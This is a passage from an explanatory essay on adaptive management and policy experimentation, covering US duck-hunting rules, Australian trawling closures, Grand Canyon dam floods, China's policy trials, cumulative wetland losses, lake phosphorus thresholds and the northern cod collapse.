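Information adds value only to the second term. Someone who counts only the current period ignores that term, so she will run an informative experiment only if it is also the best choice for the present. Similarly, the short-sighted owner in the earlier example would not pay for an exit.

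A long horizon is not enough by itself. A passive manager who counts all ten years but assumes when choosing that her beliefs will stay the same expects 9 million ducks from long seasons and 10 million from ordinary ones. She also chooses ordinary seasons, and her weights never change.

Active learning can be hard to defend in public. In the example, the trial has an even chance of halving the year's harvest, and hunters would bear that loss for the sake of later seasons. Johnson and colleagues thought that short experiments with hunting rules might bring significant benefits but would probably be politically unacceptable.

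### The rules for duck hunting

In the 1960s and early 1970s, Americans argued about how many mallards, which make up a large part of the US duck harvest, hunters could safely shoot. Hunting deaths may be additive, meaning that they come on top of deaths from other causes, so more shooting leaves fewer ducks in spring. They may also be compensatory, meaning that fewer of the remaining ducks die of other causes, which offsets at least some of the hunting. *Accumulating evidence in ecology* describes how researchers developed new methods to find out which was true and applied them to large existing datasets, with mixed results.

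The US Fish and Wildlife Service, the federal agency that sets duck hunting limits, adopted adaptive management in 1995 without waiting for the dispute to end. Each year it chooses from a short list of packages of hunting rules. Its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) gives these terms for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration routes that the agency manages separately. The last column shows the share of midcontinent adult male mallards that the agency expects hunters to take.

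| Package | Length of season | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | None | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 11.1% |

Hunters would still take a few birds with the US season closed, because Canada sets its own rules.

The agency's objective for these mallards is to maximise the total harvest over the long term, which requires a population that survives. A computer program calculates the best package for every combination of mallard numbers and prairie ponds, where many of the ducks breed. With 5 million ponds, and a liberal season the year before, the rule for 2025 was:

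| Mallards counted | Package |
|---|---|
| 4.0 million or fewer | Closed |
| 4.25 to 4.75 million | Restrictive |
| 5.0 million | Moderate |
| 5.25 million or more | Liberal |

The 2024 surveys found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the rule prescribed a liberal season.

The agency recalculates this rule every year, but it takes later harvests into account as well as the coming season's. If it counted only the coming season, the table would prescribe the liberal package for any number of ducks, because hunters take the largest share of the population under that package. The rule also allows large changes in policy. If the count fell by about a quarter, from 5.25 million to 4.0 million, the prescription would change from the liberal package to a closed season.

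The agency originally chose each season's package after that spring's survey. Following a 2013 review, it adopted a procedure of deciding the previous autumn, using older counts. Its simulations suggested that deciding earlier would not greatly change the results. The program allows for the delay by taking account of the package already chosen, whose effects no survey has yet measured. For example, with 3.3 million scaup, another kind of duck, the agency's rule prescribes a restrictive season if the previous one was restrictive, but a closed season if it was liberal. Most of Sterman's players failed to adjust in this way for orders that had not yet arrived.

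### What happened to the four models

The programme began with four models. Each assumed that hunting deaths were either additive or compensatory, and that the number of young raised by each pair fell either strongly or weakly as ducks became more numerous. The model with additive deaths and a weak breeding effect implied the most cautious hunting, while the one with compensatory deaths and a strong breeding effect implied the most liberal.

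The weights up to 2000 come from Johnson and colleagues, and those for 2019 from Koons and colleagues.

| Deaths from hunting | Breeding effect | 1995 | 1996 | 2000 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Strong | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.92 | Near 0 |
| Additive | Weak | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Compensatory | Strong | 0.25 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Near 0 |
| Compensatory | Weak | 0.25 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.28 |

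A single survey almost eliminated both compensatory models, and by 2000 the agency seemed close to an answer. By 2019 the model favoured in 2000 had almost no weight, and one of the compensatory models had recovered to 28%. The later shift reflects changes to the models as well as new surveys. In 2002 the agency revised the models extensively, adding corrections for severe gaps between their predictions and the counts, so the columns before and after that year do not compare quite the same models.

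Johnson and colleagues had already explained part of the early confidence. The calculation allowed for errors in counting ducks and ponds but treated the formulas for survival and breeding as exact. Leaving out this source of error made the weights change too quickly, as in the example with σ.

Koons and colleagues then compared the models with a forecast that used no biology and simply assumed that next year's count would equal this year's. From 1996 to 2019, that forecast had the same typical error as the model with the most weight and less than a sixth of its systematic bias. The agency's models consistently predicted too few ducks. Managers could not have used the simple forecast to set a season, because it does not account for hunting, but it provided a standard that a useful model ought to beat, which comparing the four models only with one another had not done.

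In 2022 the agency replaced the four models with an integrated population model, which combines the surveys with leg bands that hunters report and the ages of the birds they shoot. The model estimates where hunting deaths fall between fully additive and fully compensatory, rather than choosing one or the other. The 2024 estimates imply that about 69% of adult males survive the year under a liberal season, compared with 76% without hunting. If hunting deaths were fully additive, about 66% would survive under a liberal season. Scientists now learn by revising these estimates each year, and the program that calculates the hunting rule accounts for the remaining uncertainty.

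### How much better knowledge was worth

Johnson and colleagues asked in 2002 whether the agency should experiment more boldly. They first calculated how many more mallards hunters could take if managers knew which of the original four models was right than if they always remained unsure and gave all four equal weight.

If managers could have controlled the harvest exactly and had cared only about its long-term total, certainty would have been worth about 90,000 mallards a year. But the agency could choose only from its packages, and its objective at the time gave the harvest less value when the population was likely to fall below a target. Under those conditions, certainty was worth about 20,000 mallards a year, just over 1% of the harvest.

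| If this model is right | Yearly harvest when managers know it (millions) | Yearly harvest when they stay unsure (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory, strong breeding effect | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Compensatory, weak breeding effect | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Additive, strong breeding effect | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Additive, weak breeding effect | 1.42 | 1.32 |

In three of the four cases, managers would lose nothing by remaining uncertain. An experiment can't be worth more than certainty, so active learning had little to offer. Johnson and colleagues calculated the best active and passive strategies and found that the share of ducks hunters would take differed by less than one percentage point on average, and by about ten points at most. Most of the differences arose when there were fewer than 5 million mallards, where the active strategy often allowed more hunting. Johnson and colleagues concluded that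 passive learning might do nearly as well over the long term.

That conclusion assumes that one of the four models was about right, and the later forecasts cast doubt on this. The calculation also leaves out a possible benefit of an experiment, which might have shown that all four models needed replacing. Johnson and colleagues themselves worried about how mallards would respond in conditions outside past experience, where models that fit the existing data equally well can lead to different harvest recommendations. Knowledge was valuable in only one case, additive deaths with a weak breeding effect, and the revised version of that model had the most weight in 2019.

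### A long run of liberal seasons

The programme has had few different policies to learn from. Brett Leach of the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission observes that the liberal framework has been in place since 1995, whether ducks and ponds were plentiful or scarce. According to its 2024 report, the federal agency has no experience yet with the current moderate and restrictive packages. It estimates their effects by scaling down what it has measured under liberal seasons, using its original beliefs about how the packages differ.

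Over the same years, the number of mid-continent mallards changed a great deal, from 8.8 million in 1995 to 11.9 million in 2016 and 6.2 million in 2023. These swings gave scientists plenty of evidence about ponds and breeding, but less about hunting, because the hunting regulations stayed much the same. Changing the package would not entirely solve the problem, because the rule prescribes shorter seasons when ducks or ponds are scarce. If numbers then recovered, scientists would have to separate the effect of lighter hunting from that of better conditions.

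The agency did learn from one small change in 2002, when it let liberal and moderate seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It had expected this to raise the share of mallards that hunters took by about 15%, but later estimated an increase of about 4%. It cautioned that a reliable answer would still require controls and random assignment of the rules.

The long run of liberal seasons is consistent with the agency's rule, which prescribes them when mallards are plentiful. The lack of variety may have done little harm while numbers stayed high, but if they fell far enough to call for a shorter season, the agency would have to rely on its least-tested predictions.

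The yearly cycle also could not show whether the objective was right. According to Johnson and Pine, managers eventually recognised that the largest sustainable harvest was a poor stand-in for what hunters valued, which was taking part in hunting and enjoying it. Researchers call this double-loop learning because it changes objectives and assumptions as well as actions.

### The 2026 count

Dry breeding grounds prompted talk of restrictive seasons in 2025 (Outdoor News, 2025), but the rule still prescribed a liberal season for 2026–27. The next survey found wetter conditions. *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) estimated that there were 4.8 million ponds, up 14% on the year before, and 33.4 million ducks, about the same as in 2025. Mallards fell by 11% to 5.9 million, which was 26% below their long-term average and, according to Split Reed's *Mallard Population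 Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026), the lowest figure in 33 years.

The 5.9 million figure cannot be used directly in the hunting rule because it includes Alaska and omits the Great Lakes states, while the rule's count does the opposite. But the margin above the cutoff for liberal seasons appears to be shrinking. With 4.75 million ponds, the 2025 version of the rule switched from liberal to moderate seasons at 5.25 million mallards. HuntingLife expects the agency to recommend liberal seasons in all four flyways again for 2027–28, although hunters in the Atlantic Flyway will have a reduced limit of three mallards a day.

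The agency also changed how it puts its decisions into force. Until 2026, the federal regulations expired after every season, and officials had to publish at least four documents to open the next one. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces this process with a memorandum issued every three years. The first covers the seasons from 2026–27 to 2028–29, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). Officials will still survey the birds and decide on the harvest every year. They can replace the memorandum early if the rule calls for a different package; otherwise, the existing limits will stay in force.

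## How often policy experiments have produced learning

The American duck-hunting programme has repeated its cycle of prediction, survey and revision every year since 1995. Few other attempts at adaptive management have got that far, and most ended before anyone tested a policy.

### Counting the attempts

Carl Walters, who helped develop adaptive management, reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had taken part in over twenty years (Walters 1997, *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*). Seven led to fairly large experiments, but only two of those were well planned statistically, with enough repeated trials and enough untreated cases for comparison. In two other exercises, the planners could not think of a practical experiment. The remaining 16 either disappeared without a visible result or got stuck in endless computer modelling.

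Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) reported more than 100 case studies, on subjects ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. He judged most of them failures because nobody had started an experimental programme. The handful of programmes that did start had serious monitoring problems.

In *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer searched a database and found 1,336 articles, of which only 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. Even these 13 varied enormously in whether they did basic things such as comparing alternative actions.

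In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Adaptive Management Approaches*, McFadden, Hiller and Tyre (2011) searched the 2000 to 2009 issues of eight journals. They found 96 articles that discussed adaptive management in some depth and sorted them by how far the work had gone.

| What the article did | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| Discussed the theory | 17 |
| Suggested the method for a particular problem | 40 |
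| Worked out a plan for a particular problem | 23 |
| Reported action, monitoring and use of the results | 13 |
| Advised against the method | 3 |

They had expected plans and applications to become more common over the decade, but only the share of suggestions grew.

McFadden and colleagues also compared two schools of adaptive management. One, closer to Holling's workshops, builds complex models of a whole ecosystem and insists on experiments. The other settles the objectives and options first, then builds a simple model around the decision, as the duck-hunting programme does. Five of the first school's 46 articles reported putting the method into practice, compared with seven of the second school's 23. These numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance, but the second school does avoid one obstacle, since managers need not risk an experiment that may miss their objective.

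Reports of success also warrant some caution. Among 187 papers from 2009 that used the term "adaptive management", 15 reported applying the method, and on average these described fewer than five of its eight standard components. Nine of the 15 reported success and one reported failure. None of the 15 compared its results with what a different kind of management would have achieved.

These counts are rough, because managers may not bother to publish programmes that work and agencies have little reason to write up ones they quietly dropped. But Walters relied on his own experience and the others on journals, and they all found many more proposals than experiments.

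### Experiments that never started

A drug can fail to help patients because it doesn't work or because they never take it. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to 100 people, 20 take it, and 10 of those recover because of it. A health service deciding whether to pay for the prescriptions should expect a success rate of 10%. A patient who is certain to take the drug can hope for something closer to 50%.

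In most of the failures that Walters counted, no large experiment was ever run. On his 1997 figures, a planning exercise had a 28% chance of leading to a large experiment and an 8% chance of leading to a well-planned one. These low rates are a serious weakness in a method that agencies are supposed to use. But they provide little evidence about how much managers learn from a good experiment, because there have been so few.

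The experiments that did start may also have been the easy ones, so their success rate may not hold for harder cases. Walters noted that most of those under way had a single lead agency and a few dedicated people who kept them going. Planning had floundered on the Columbia River and in the Florida Everglades, where several agencies had overlapping duties.

Managers are sometimes right not to start a policy experiment. To find out whether fishing or the environment drives the number of young Pacific halibut, they would have to let heavy fishing continue while the stock declined. Walters accepted that this experiment would be too costly and too risky.

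Planning can also settle some questions without an experiment. On the Kootenai River, which runs through Montana and British Columbia, endangered white sturgeon stopped producing enough young after engineers built the Libby Dam. The suspected causes were lower summer flows, lost nutrients and lost backwater habitat. Walters and a colleague simulated each one. The loss of backwaters should have caused the failure many years before it happened, and the loss of nutrients several years after. Only the change in summer flows fitted the dates, so managers could avoid spending money on fertilising the river to help the sturgeon.

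History is often less helpful. In the Great Lakes, fishing and the number of invasive sea lampreys, which feed on other fish, both rose sharply at about the same time, and the lake trout population then collapsed. Models in which either one caused the collapse can fit that record. To tell such causes apart, someone has to change one and leave the other alone.

### Trawling on the North West Shelf

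Australian scientists ran a policy experiment on the North West Shelf, a fishing ground off Western Australia that Taiwanese trawlers had fished heavily since the early 1970s. Valuable emperors and snappers had become scarce, while less valuable lizardfish and threadfin bream had become more common. The nets were also bringing up fewer sponges from the seabed. Keith Sainsbury and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, considered four explanations for these changes.

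| Explanation | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Separate responses | Each kind of fish had responded to fishing in its own way |
| Release | Emperors and snappers had held the other fish down until trawlers removed them |
| Displacement | Lizardfish and bream had multiplied for some other reason and held emperors and snappers down |
| Habitat | Trawl nets had destroyed the sponges and other seabed life that emperors and snappers need |

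More years of the same fishing would not have shown which explanation was right, because the fishing, the seabed and the mix of fish were all changing together. If the habitat explanation was right, the fishery could recover its valuable species by replacing trawl nets with traps, which do much less damage to the seabed. Otherwise, closing the grounds to trawlers might mean giving up a large catch for little benefit.

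The scientists first estimated the value of various experiments, accounting for the catch the fleet would lose during them. Managers then divided the area into zones. They closed one to trawling in 1985 and another in 1987, and left a third open, while research ships surveyed all three.

The open zone showed what would have happened without a closure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey's catch of snapper rises from 10 to 16 in a closed zone and from 10 to 12 in the open one. Good conditions probably account for 2 of the 6 extra fish in the closed zone, and the closure for the other 4. The different starting dates also helped, because a run of good weather is unlikely to explain a recovery that begins in 1985 in one zone and in 1987 in another.

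Emperors and snappers increased where trawling had stopped and kept declining where it continued. Small seabed organisms followed the same pattern, although large sponges recovered slowly if at all. The habitat explanation became the most probable of the four, but several years of surveys did not rule out the release explanation. Managers later kept trawlers out of much of the area and developed a trap fishery there.

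The circumstances were favourable. The managers could split the seabed into comparable parts, and the Australian government controlled who fished there. The boats that lost their fishing grounds were mostly foreign, which probably made the closures easier to impose. Environmental groups bitterly opposed an experiment on the Great Barrier Reef that was to measure the effects of fishing by comparing reefs. According to Walters, they wanted more reefs closed and argued that computer models could show the effects of fishing.

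### Floods in the Grand Canyon

The Grand Canyon cannot be divided into zones in the same way, because all its water comes past one dam. The US government finished Glen Canyon Dam, 25 kilometres upstream of the national park, in 1963. By 1974 scientists had found that the sandbars downstream were eroding, according to Eos' *Building Sandbars in the Grand Canyon*. Annual floods had once replenished the bars with sediment, which now settled in Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam. Plants and animals depend on the sandbars, and river travellers camp on them.

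In 1996 officials released a large artificial flood to rebuild the sandbars. Rob Billerbeck of the National Park Service told KJZZ (2016), an Arizona radio station, that it was only a partial success. The planners had thought high water alone would pick up the sediment. After further floods in 2004 and 2008, the government adopted a rule in 2012 that links floods to the supply of sand. Most of this sand comes from the Paria River, which joins the Colorado below the dam. If storms wash enough of it into the Colorado between July and November, officials may hold a flood that autumn.

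The experiments had therefore changed the policy. Under the new rule, officials released floods in November of 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018. Learning about fish was harder, partly because they respond more slowly. A flood can build a beach in days, but Walters estimated that fish and other vertebrates usually take at least a decade or two to show their full response to a new policy. Earth magazine reported that, after seven floods of various sizes, scientists still did not know enough about how sediment, water and fish affect one another.

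Drought then disrupted the flood schedule. Grams, Topping and Salter (2025), in *Implementation of controlled floods for sediment management on the Colorado River*, explain that Lake Powell fell too low for floods in the usual season, while smaller releases from the dam changed where sand built up. In April 2023, after a winter of unusually low releases, officials tried a spring flood instead, and it built sandbars at least as well as the earlier floods had. The researchers concluded that officials might still be able to maintain the sandbars in a long drought, but probably only by substantially changing how they run the dam.

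In another experiment, scientists predicted that steady weekend releases from the dam would produce more midges, an important food for fish. Midges lay their eggs at the waterline, and the eggs dry out if the river drops. The *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan*, from the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, reports no increase in midges after three summers of trials. Caddisflies, another insect, did become more common, and anglers caught more trout. Because the scientists had stated their prediction beforehand, they could not easily present the increase in caddisflies as the result they had wanted.

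The most urgent experiment was a response to smallmouth bass. As Lake Powell shrank, bass from its warm surface water passed through the dam's turbines and began to threaten the humpback chub, a protected native fish. Bass spawn only if the river is warm enough, so in 2024 officials released colder water from deeper in the lake, which bypasses the turbines and generates no power. In 2025 they started later and cooled a shorter stretch of river, planning to use less than a quarter as much bypass water as in 2024. Officials say bass did not spawn successfully in either year.

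This looks like a good example of revising a policy to make it cheaper, but officials had also altered a backwater called the 12-mile slough, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller release achieved by itself.

In 2026 the agency released no cold water. It considers a release when the river averages more than about 60°F (16°C) for three straight days. According to the Associated Press' *Officials will not release cool water from Colorado River* (2026), the river had regularly exceeded that temperature for more than a month and had reached about 69°F. But Lake Powell was only 23% full after the worst snowpack on record, and the agency did not want to lose more electricity. Utilities said a release would have forced them to spend millions of dollars on replacement power.

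The floods had stopped too. Loomis (2025), in *Feds won't flood the #GrandCanyon this spring*, reported that officials had refused a spring flood because of work on the dam and in the river. The Bureau of Reclamation (2025) recorded that there was enough sand for a flood that autumn, but operational limits and a government shutdown prevented it. By September 2026, conditions had again met the scientific thresholds for releases to help the canyon's ecosystems and recreation, but Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reported that the Trump administration had decided against them.

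These refusals differ from experiments that never start, because officials had good evidence that cold water stops bass from spawning and decided that electricity mattered more that year. Even with evidence of what a release would do for the chub, officials have to judge how many dollars a safer chub population is worth. The refusals still interrupt further learning, because scientists get no new floods to study.

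### Disputes over who decides

At Glen Canyon, a 25-seat group with competing interests, including tribes, states, power buyers, anglers and environmental organisations, advises the Secretary of the Interior, who makes the decisions. Officials use thresholds for sand and temperature only to decide when to consider a release, and they don't have to order one when the thresholds are met.

The dispute over the Missouri River led to decades of lawsuits and fights over legislation. The river's dams serve shipping, irrigation, flood control and power, and the river is home to an endangered fish, the pallid sturgeon. Congress eventually authorised a committee through which federal agencies, states, tribes and private groups could advise on the recovery of endangered species. Johnson and Pine credit the committee with giving more people a voice and bringing in social and economic concerns. An independent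 scientific review also created enough trust for recommendations on adaptive management to move forward.

But some members also worked outside the committee to limit what the recovery programme could do. A group that expects to lose from an experiment has little reason to accept its result if it can get the experiment stopped elsewhere. Johnson and Pine conclude that such programmes need not only participation but also clear authority and a formal process that can withstand political pressure.

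### China's policy trials

China's central ministries regularly try a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. For *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected records of more than 600 such trials since 1980. Their results show how a government can run many experiments and still learn the wrong lessons.

In more than 80% of the trials, the places chosen were richer than average. Wang and Yang attributed much of this to differing incentives at different levels of government. The country benefits from an accurate test, but an official whose career depends on the outcome benefits from a successful one. Local politicians also put extra resources into making the trials succeed but did not repeat that effort when the policy went nationwide.

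Suppose a training programme raises incomes by 2% in an ordinary county. The trial takes place in a rich county, where good employers add another 1% and extra money and attention from local leaders add 2% more, so the measured gain is 5%. If the programme is worth its cost only when it raises incomes by at least 3%, the government will adopt it and be disappointed by the results in ordinary counties.

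Running more trials does not solve this problem. If every site is rich and every local leader tries unusually hard, the average of 600 trials will still be close to 5%, and the government will be more confident in the wrong number. Choosing sites by lottery would remove the bias from rich sites but not the bias from extra effort, because local leaders would still know that their superiors were watching.

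The government could correct for both biases if it knew their size. Wang and Yang found that it only partly did so, and the biases therefore affected which policies it adopted nationally. The trials may still have been better than adopting every policy everywhere at once, since they could expose policies that failed even under favourable conditions.

### Causes in institutions and causes in the problem

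Some of these experiments failed because of the people and organisations involved, while others faced difficulties that would have troubled anyone.

**Blame** is one of the institutional causes. Agency staff told Walters that they had to sound certain to keep their credibility, and he found that scientists who assess fish stocks routinely present their results with more confidence than the data justify. To run an experiment, an agency has to admit that it does not know what will work. The harms of an experiment, such as angry users and the risk of an embarrassing result, are immediate, while the harms of delay usually come later, and the problem may even go away by itself. Walters argued that doing nothing can be the rational choice for an official in this position.

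Limited budgets also keep policy experiments from producing learning. In 2007 Walters listed three main reasons for failure: a lack of resources for monitoring, decision-makers' unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people prepared to lead. But agencies sometimes spend large sums without learning much. On the Columbia River, they raised spring flows to help young salmon reach the sea, which cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Other influences on the salmon were changing at the same time, so nobody could isolate the effect of the higher flows. Alternating high and ordinary flows would have cost less and made that effect easier to isolate.

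An experiment can also be cheap compared with the alternative. On the Hudson River, nuclear power plants were killing fish larvae, and environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost as much as $1 billion. Walters proposed having the plants refuel at the same time, so that fewer larvae would die in some years than in others and scientists could measure the difference. That would have cost several million dollars a year. If the owner faced even a 10% chance of having to build the towers, the expected cost was $100 million, enough to pay for a $5 million-a-year experiment for twenty years. Walters conceded that the owner had no objective way to know whether the chance was really 10%.

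**Turnover** makes long experiments harder to sustain. If a fish population takes twenty years to respond, the experiment spans five presidential terms. At Glen Canyon, the advisory group got a new chair in February 2026, and by August three of its 25 seats were vacant, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026). Even a short delay may leave a hard decision to an official's successor.

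The other causes lie in the problem itself. One is a **weak signal**. Suppose a fish population typically varies by 30% from year to year, and a new policy raises its average by 10%. If the years are independent, managers would need 72 years of counts before the change and 72 after it for the effect to reach twice its standard error.

**Missing controls** make a weak effect harder to detect. If the managers in that example also counted fish in a similar river without the policy, the two populations might rise and fall together, and the gap between them might vary by only 10%. The managers could then detect the effect with eight years of counts on each side of the policy change instead of 72, but the Grand Canyon has no similar river to use as a control.

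Without controls, people can also see effects that do not exist. In *Appraising Adaptive Management*, Lee (1999) points out that agencies usually step in when things are unusually bad, and that extreme conditions tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a fish stock that averages 100 falls to 60 and the agency acts, the next year's count will probably be higher even if the policy does nothing. Lee calls the resulting mistakes "superstitious learning".

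**Slow response** delays the evidence and makes the experiment look like a poor investment, because the costs come at the start and the benefits come much later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of $100 in twenty years is worth about $55 today, and at 7% it is worth about $26.

It is difficult to say which group of causes matters more. In *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on wildlife and counted the obstacles for which the papers gave evidence. They attributed 73% of these obstacles to the management process, 14% to laws and institutions, and 13% to the ecosystem. These figures seem to point to people as the main cause, although the process category includes difficulties with monitoring and modelling that arise partly because the problem is hard. The figures also reflect how often papers mention an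 obstacle, not how much damage it does.

The two groups also interact. With more money for monitoring, an agency can detect a weaker signal, and with enough authority, it can create controls by treating some places differently, as Australia did on the North West Shelf.

A software agent might avoid only the institutional obstacles to learning. It has no career to protect, and it can keep the same objective and records for twenty years. Its owners may still refuse its experiments or decline to pay for its data. Even if they approved and funded everything, the agent would have only one Grand Canyon to study, and the fish would take just as long to respond.

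## Thresholds and harms that build up across small decisions

The experiments on the Colorado River and the North West Shelf each measured the effect of one policy change. Some damage is hard to detect this way because no single decision causes much of it. Lindblom's watchdogs can overlook it for the same reason.

### Fifty-one wetland permits

Suppose a county has 1,000 hectares of wetland, and each building permit removes 1% of what remains. After *n* permits, the share left is 0.99 to the power *n*.

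| Permits granted | Wetland left (hectares) | Taken by the latest permit (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10.0 |
| 22 | 802 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 605 | 6.1 |
| 51 | 599 | 6.1 |

An official who compares each application with the present state sees a 1% loss every time, and the loss in hectares gets smaller. The 51st permit takes the wetland below 60% of its original area, but to him it looks just like the 50th. He has now approved, in small pieces, a 40% loss that he would probably have refused as a single application.

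If he measures from a fixed baseline, the original 1,000 hectares, he sees that the 51st permit raises the total loss from 39.5% to 40.1%. He still needs a rule for when to stop. A limit on the size of each step would have stopped none of the 51 permits, but a cumulative limit of 20% makes him refuse the 23rd, even though it would take only eight hectares. The cumulative limit also gives him a reason to turn down weak applications from the start, because each permit uses up part of a fixed allowance, and a car park approved now leaves less room for a hospital later.

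The limit works only while the baseline stays fixed. If the county measured the 20% from the wetland remaining at the start of each decade, it could lose 36% of the original area in two decades and 49% in three.

### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn gave the problem its usual name in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His example was the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but their separate choices to travel by car, bus and plane ended the service. He argued that the market can combine the choices of a hundred consumers into one large outcome that the same people might have voted against. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his remark that a consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses.

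Suppose, for example, that each of 1,000 residents would pay $60 a year to have a railway available when the roads are bad, but spends only $10 a year on tickets. The railway is worth $60,000 a year to them but earns $10,000. If it costs $40,000 a year to run, it will close, and no resident can save it by buying another ticket.

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to nature. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970, although nobody had planned it and the public would probably have voted to keep them. A loss of about 3.4% a year adds up to that much over 20 years. In the Florida Everglades, people added canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time. Together these reduced the flow of water into the national park, made droughts worse and encouraged destructive fires.

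Odum wanted higher levels of government to consider the whole system, but he was not hopeful. He thought that large agencies often leave decisions to lower levels by default, that politicians find it easier to rule on a single tract of land, and that scientists build careers on small problems.

These cases mix two failures. In the wetland example, one official makes every decision and forgets the total. Suppose instead that 51 towns each issue one permit. Each permit earns its town $3 million and causes $10 million of flood damage, spread evenly across all the towns, so a town bears only about $0.2 million of the damage from its own permit. If all 51 issue permits, each town gains $3 million and loses $10 million.

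A record of the total would help the forgetful official, who has every reason to act on it, but not the towns, because a town that knows the exact total still gains $2.8 million by issuing its permit. Towns, fishing fleets or AI agents that share a resource need a common limit or a charge for the damage, and somebody with the authority to enforce it.

### A lake that stays murky

The wetland shrinks a little with each permit, so an official who finally adds up the losses can still keep the remaining 599 hectares. Other systems have a threshold, a point beyond which a small disturbance causes a large change.

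A shallow lake can behave this way when phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds its algae. In 1999 the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues published a simple model of such a lake. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, used it to study how people and lakes affect each other. In simplified units, the model is

yearly change in phosphorus = *a* − *b*·*x* + *x*²/(1 + *x*²),

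where *x* is the phosphorus in the water and *a* is the amount that enters each year. The term *b*·*x* is what flows out or settles. The last term is phosphorus that returns from the mud. It is tiny in a clear lake, but when there are many algae, their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom, and the mud then releases much more.

The table shows where the lake settles if *b* is 0.52 and people first raise *a* slowly, then lower it again.

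| Phosphorus entering each year (*a*) | Level in the lake as inputs rise | Level as inputs fall again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.37 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The step from 0.06 to 0.07 raises the level by 0.07. The next step, to 0.08, is the same size but has about 18 times the effect, because it crosses a threshold at 0.0735. An official who extrapolated from the previous step would have expected a level of 0.31.

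Undoing the last step by returning inputs to 0.07 does not restore the lake. Its phosphorus stays at 1.42 because the mud keeps supplying more, and the lake becomes clear again only when inputs fall below about 0.0196, roughly a quarter of the level that tipped it. This dependence on the system's history is called hysteresis. In lakes that lose phosphorus more slowly, with *b* below 0.5, even cutting inputs to zero may not be enough. With *b* above about 0.65, there is no threshold, and the lake recovers along the same path by which it got worse.

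The change also starts slowly. After inputs increase to 0.08, the level takes about 16 years to rise from 0.24 to 0.35, then passes 1.0 about 25 years later. The lake clears if officials return inputs to 0.07 within about the first 22 years, but not if they wait longer. Yearly reviews give them many chances to reverse the increase in time, but the water still looks fairly good at most of those reviews.

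Real lakes fit the model less well. Meyers describes Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80% in 1973. By 1981 the bottom water still lacked oxygen, because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. That agrees with the model, but eight years is too short to tell whether the lake was stuck or recovering slowly. Capon (2015) reviewed freshwater studies and found little empirical evidence of shifts between alternative stable states, except in some shallow temperate lakes.

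The lack of evidence is a reason not to assume that every ecosystem has a threshold. It gives less reason to conclude that a particular lake has none, because records from before a shift contain little sign of conditions after it. According to *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes*, statistical models fitted to past data tend to underestimate the chance of such a shift.

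### The collapse of northern cod

For about a century before 1950, boats caught around 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year off Newfoundland and Labrador, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992). Foreign trawlers then arrived in large numbers, and the catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 before falling to 138,000 in 1978.

In 1977, Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast. It set a new quota each year, aiming to take only about 16% of the fishable stock. The stock grew, and in 1982 a government task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Companies invested heavily in boats and processing plants.

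| Year | Quota (thousand tonnes) | Catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 |
| 1986 | 266 | 251 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |
| 1992 | 120 | Fishery closed in July |

In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy, who had assessed the stock, later explained what had gone wrong. They had two main indicators: the catch rate of commercial boats, which more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and a research survey, which always gave a gloomier picture. By their account, they usually chose a figure about midway between the two, with no good reason for weighting them equally.

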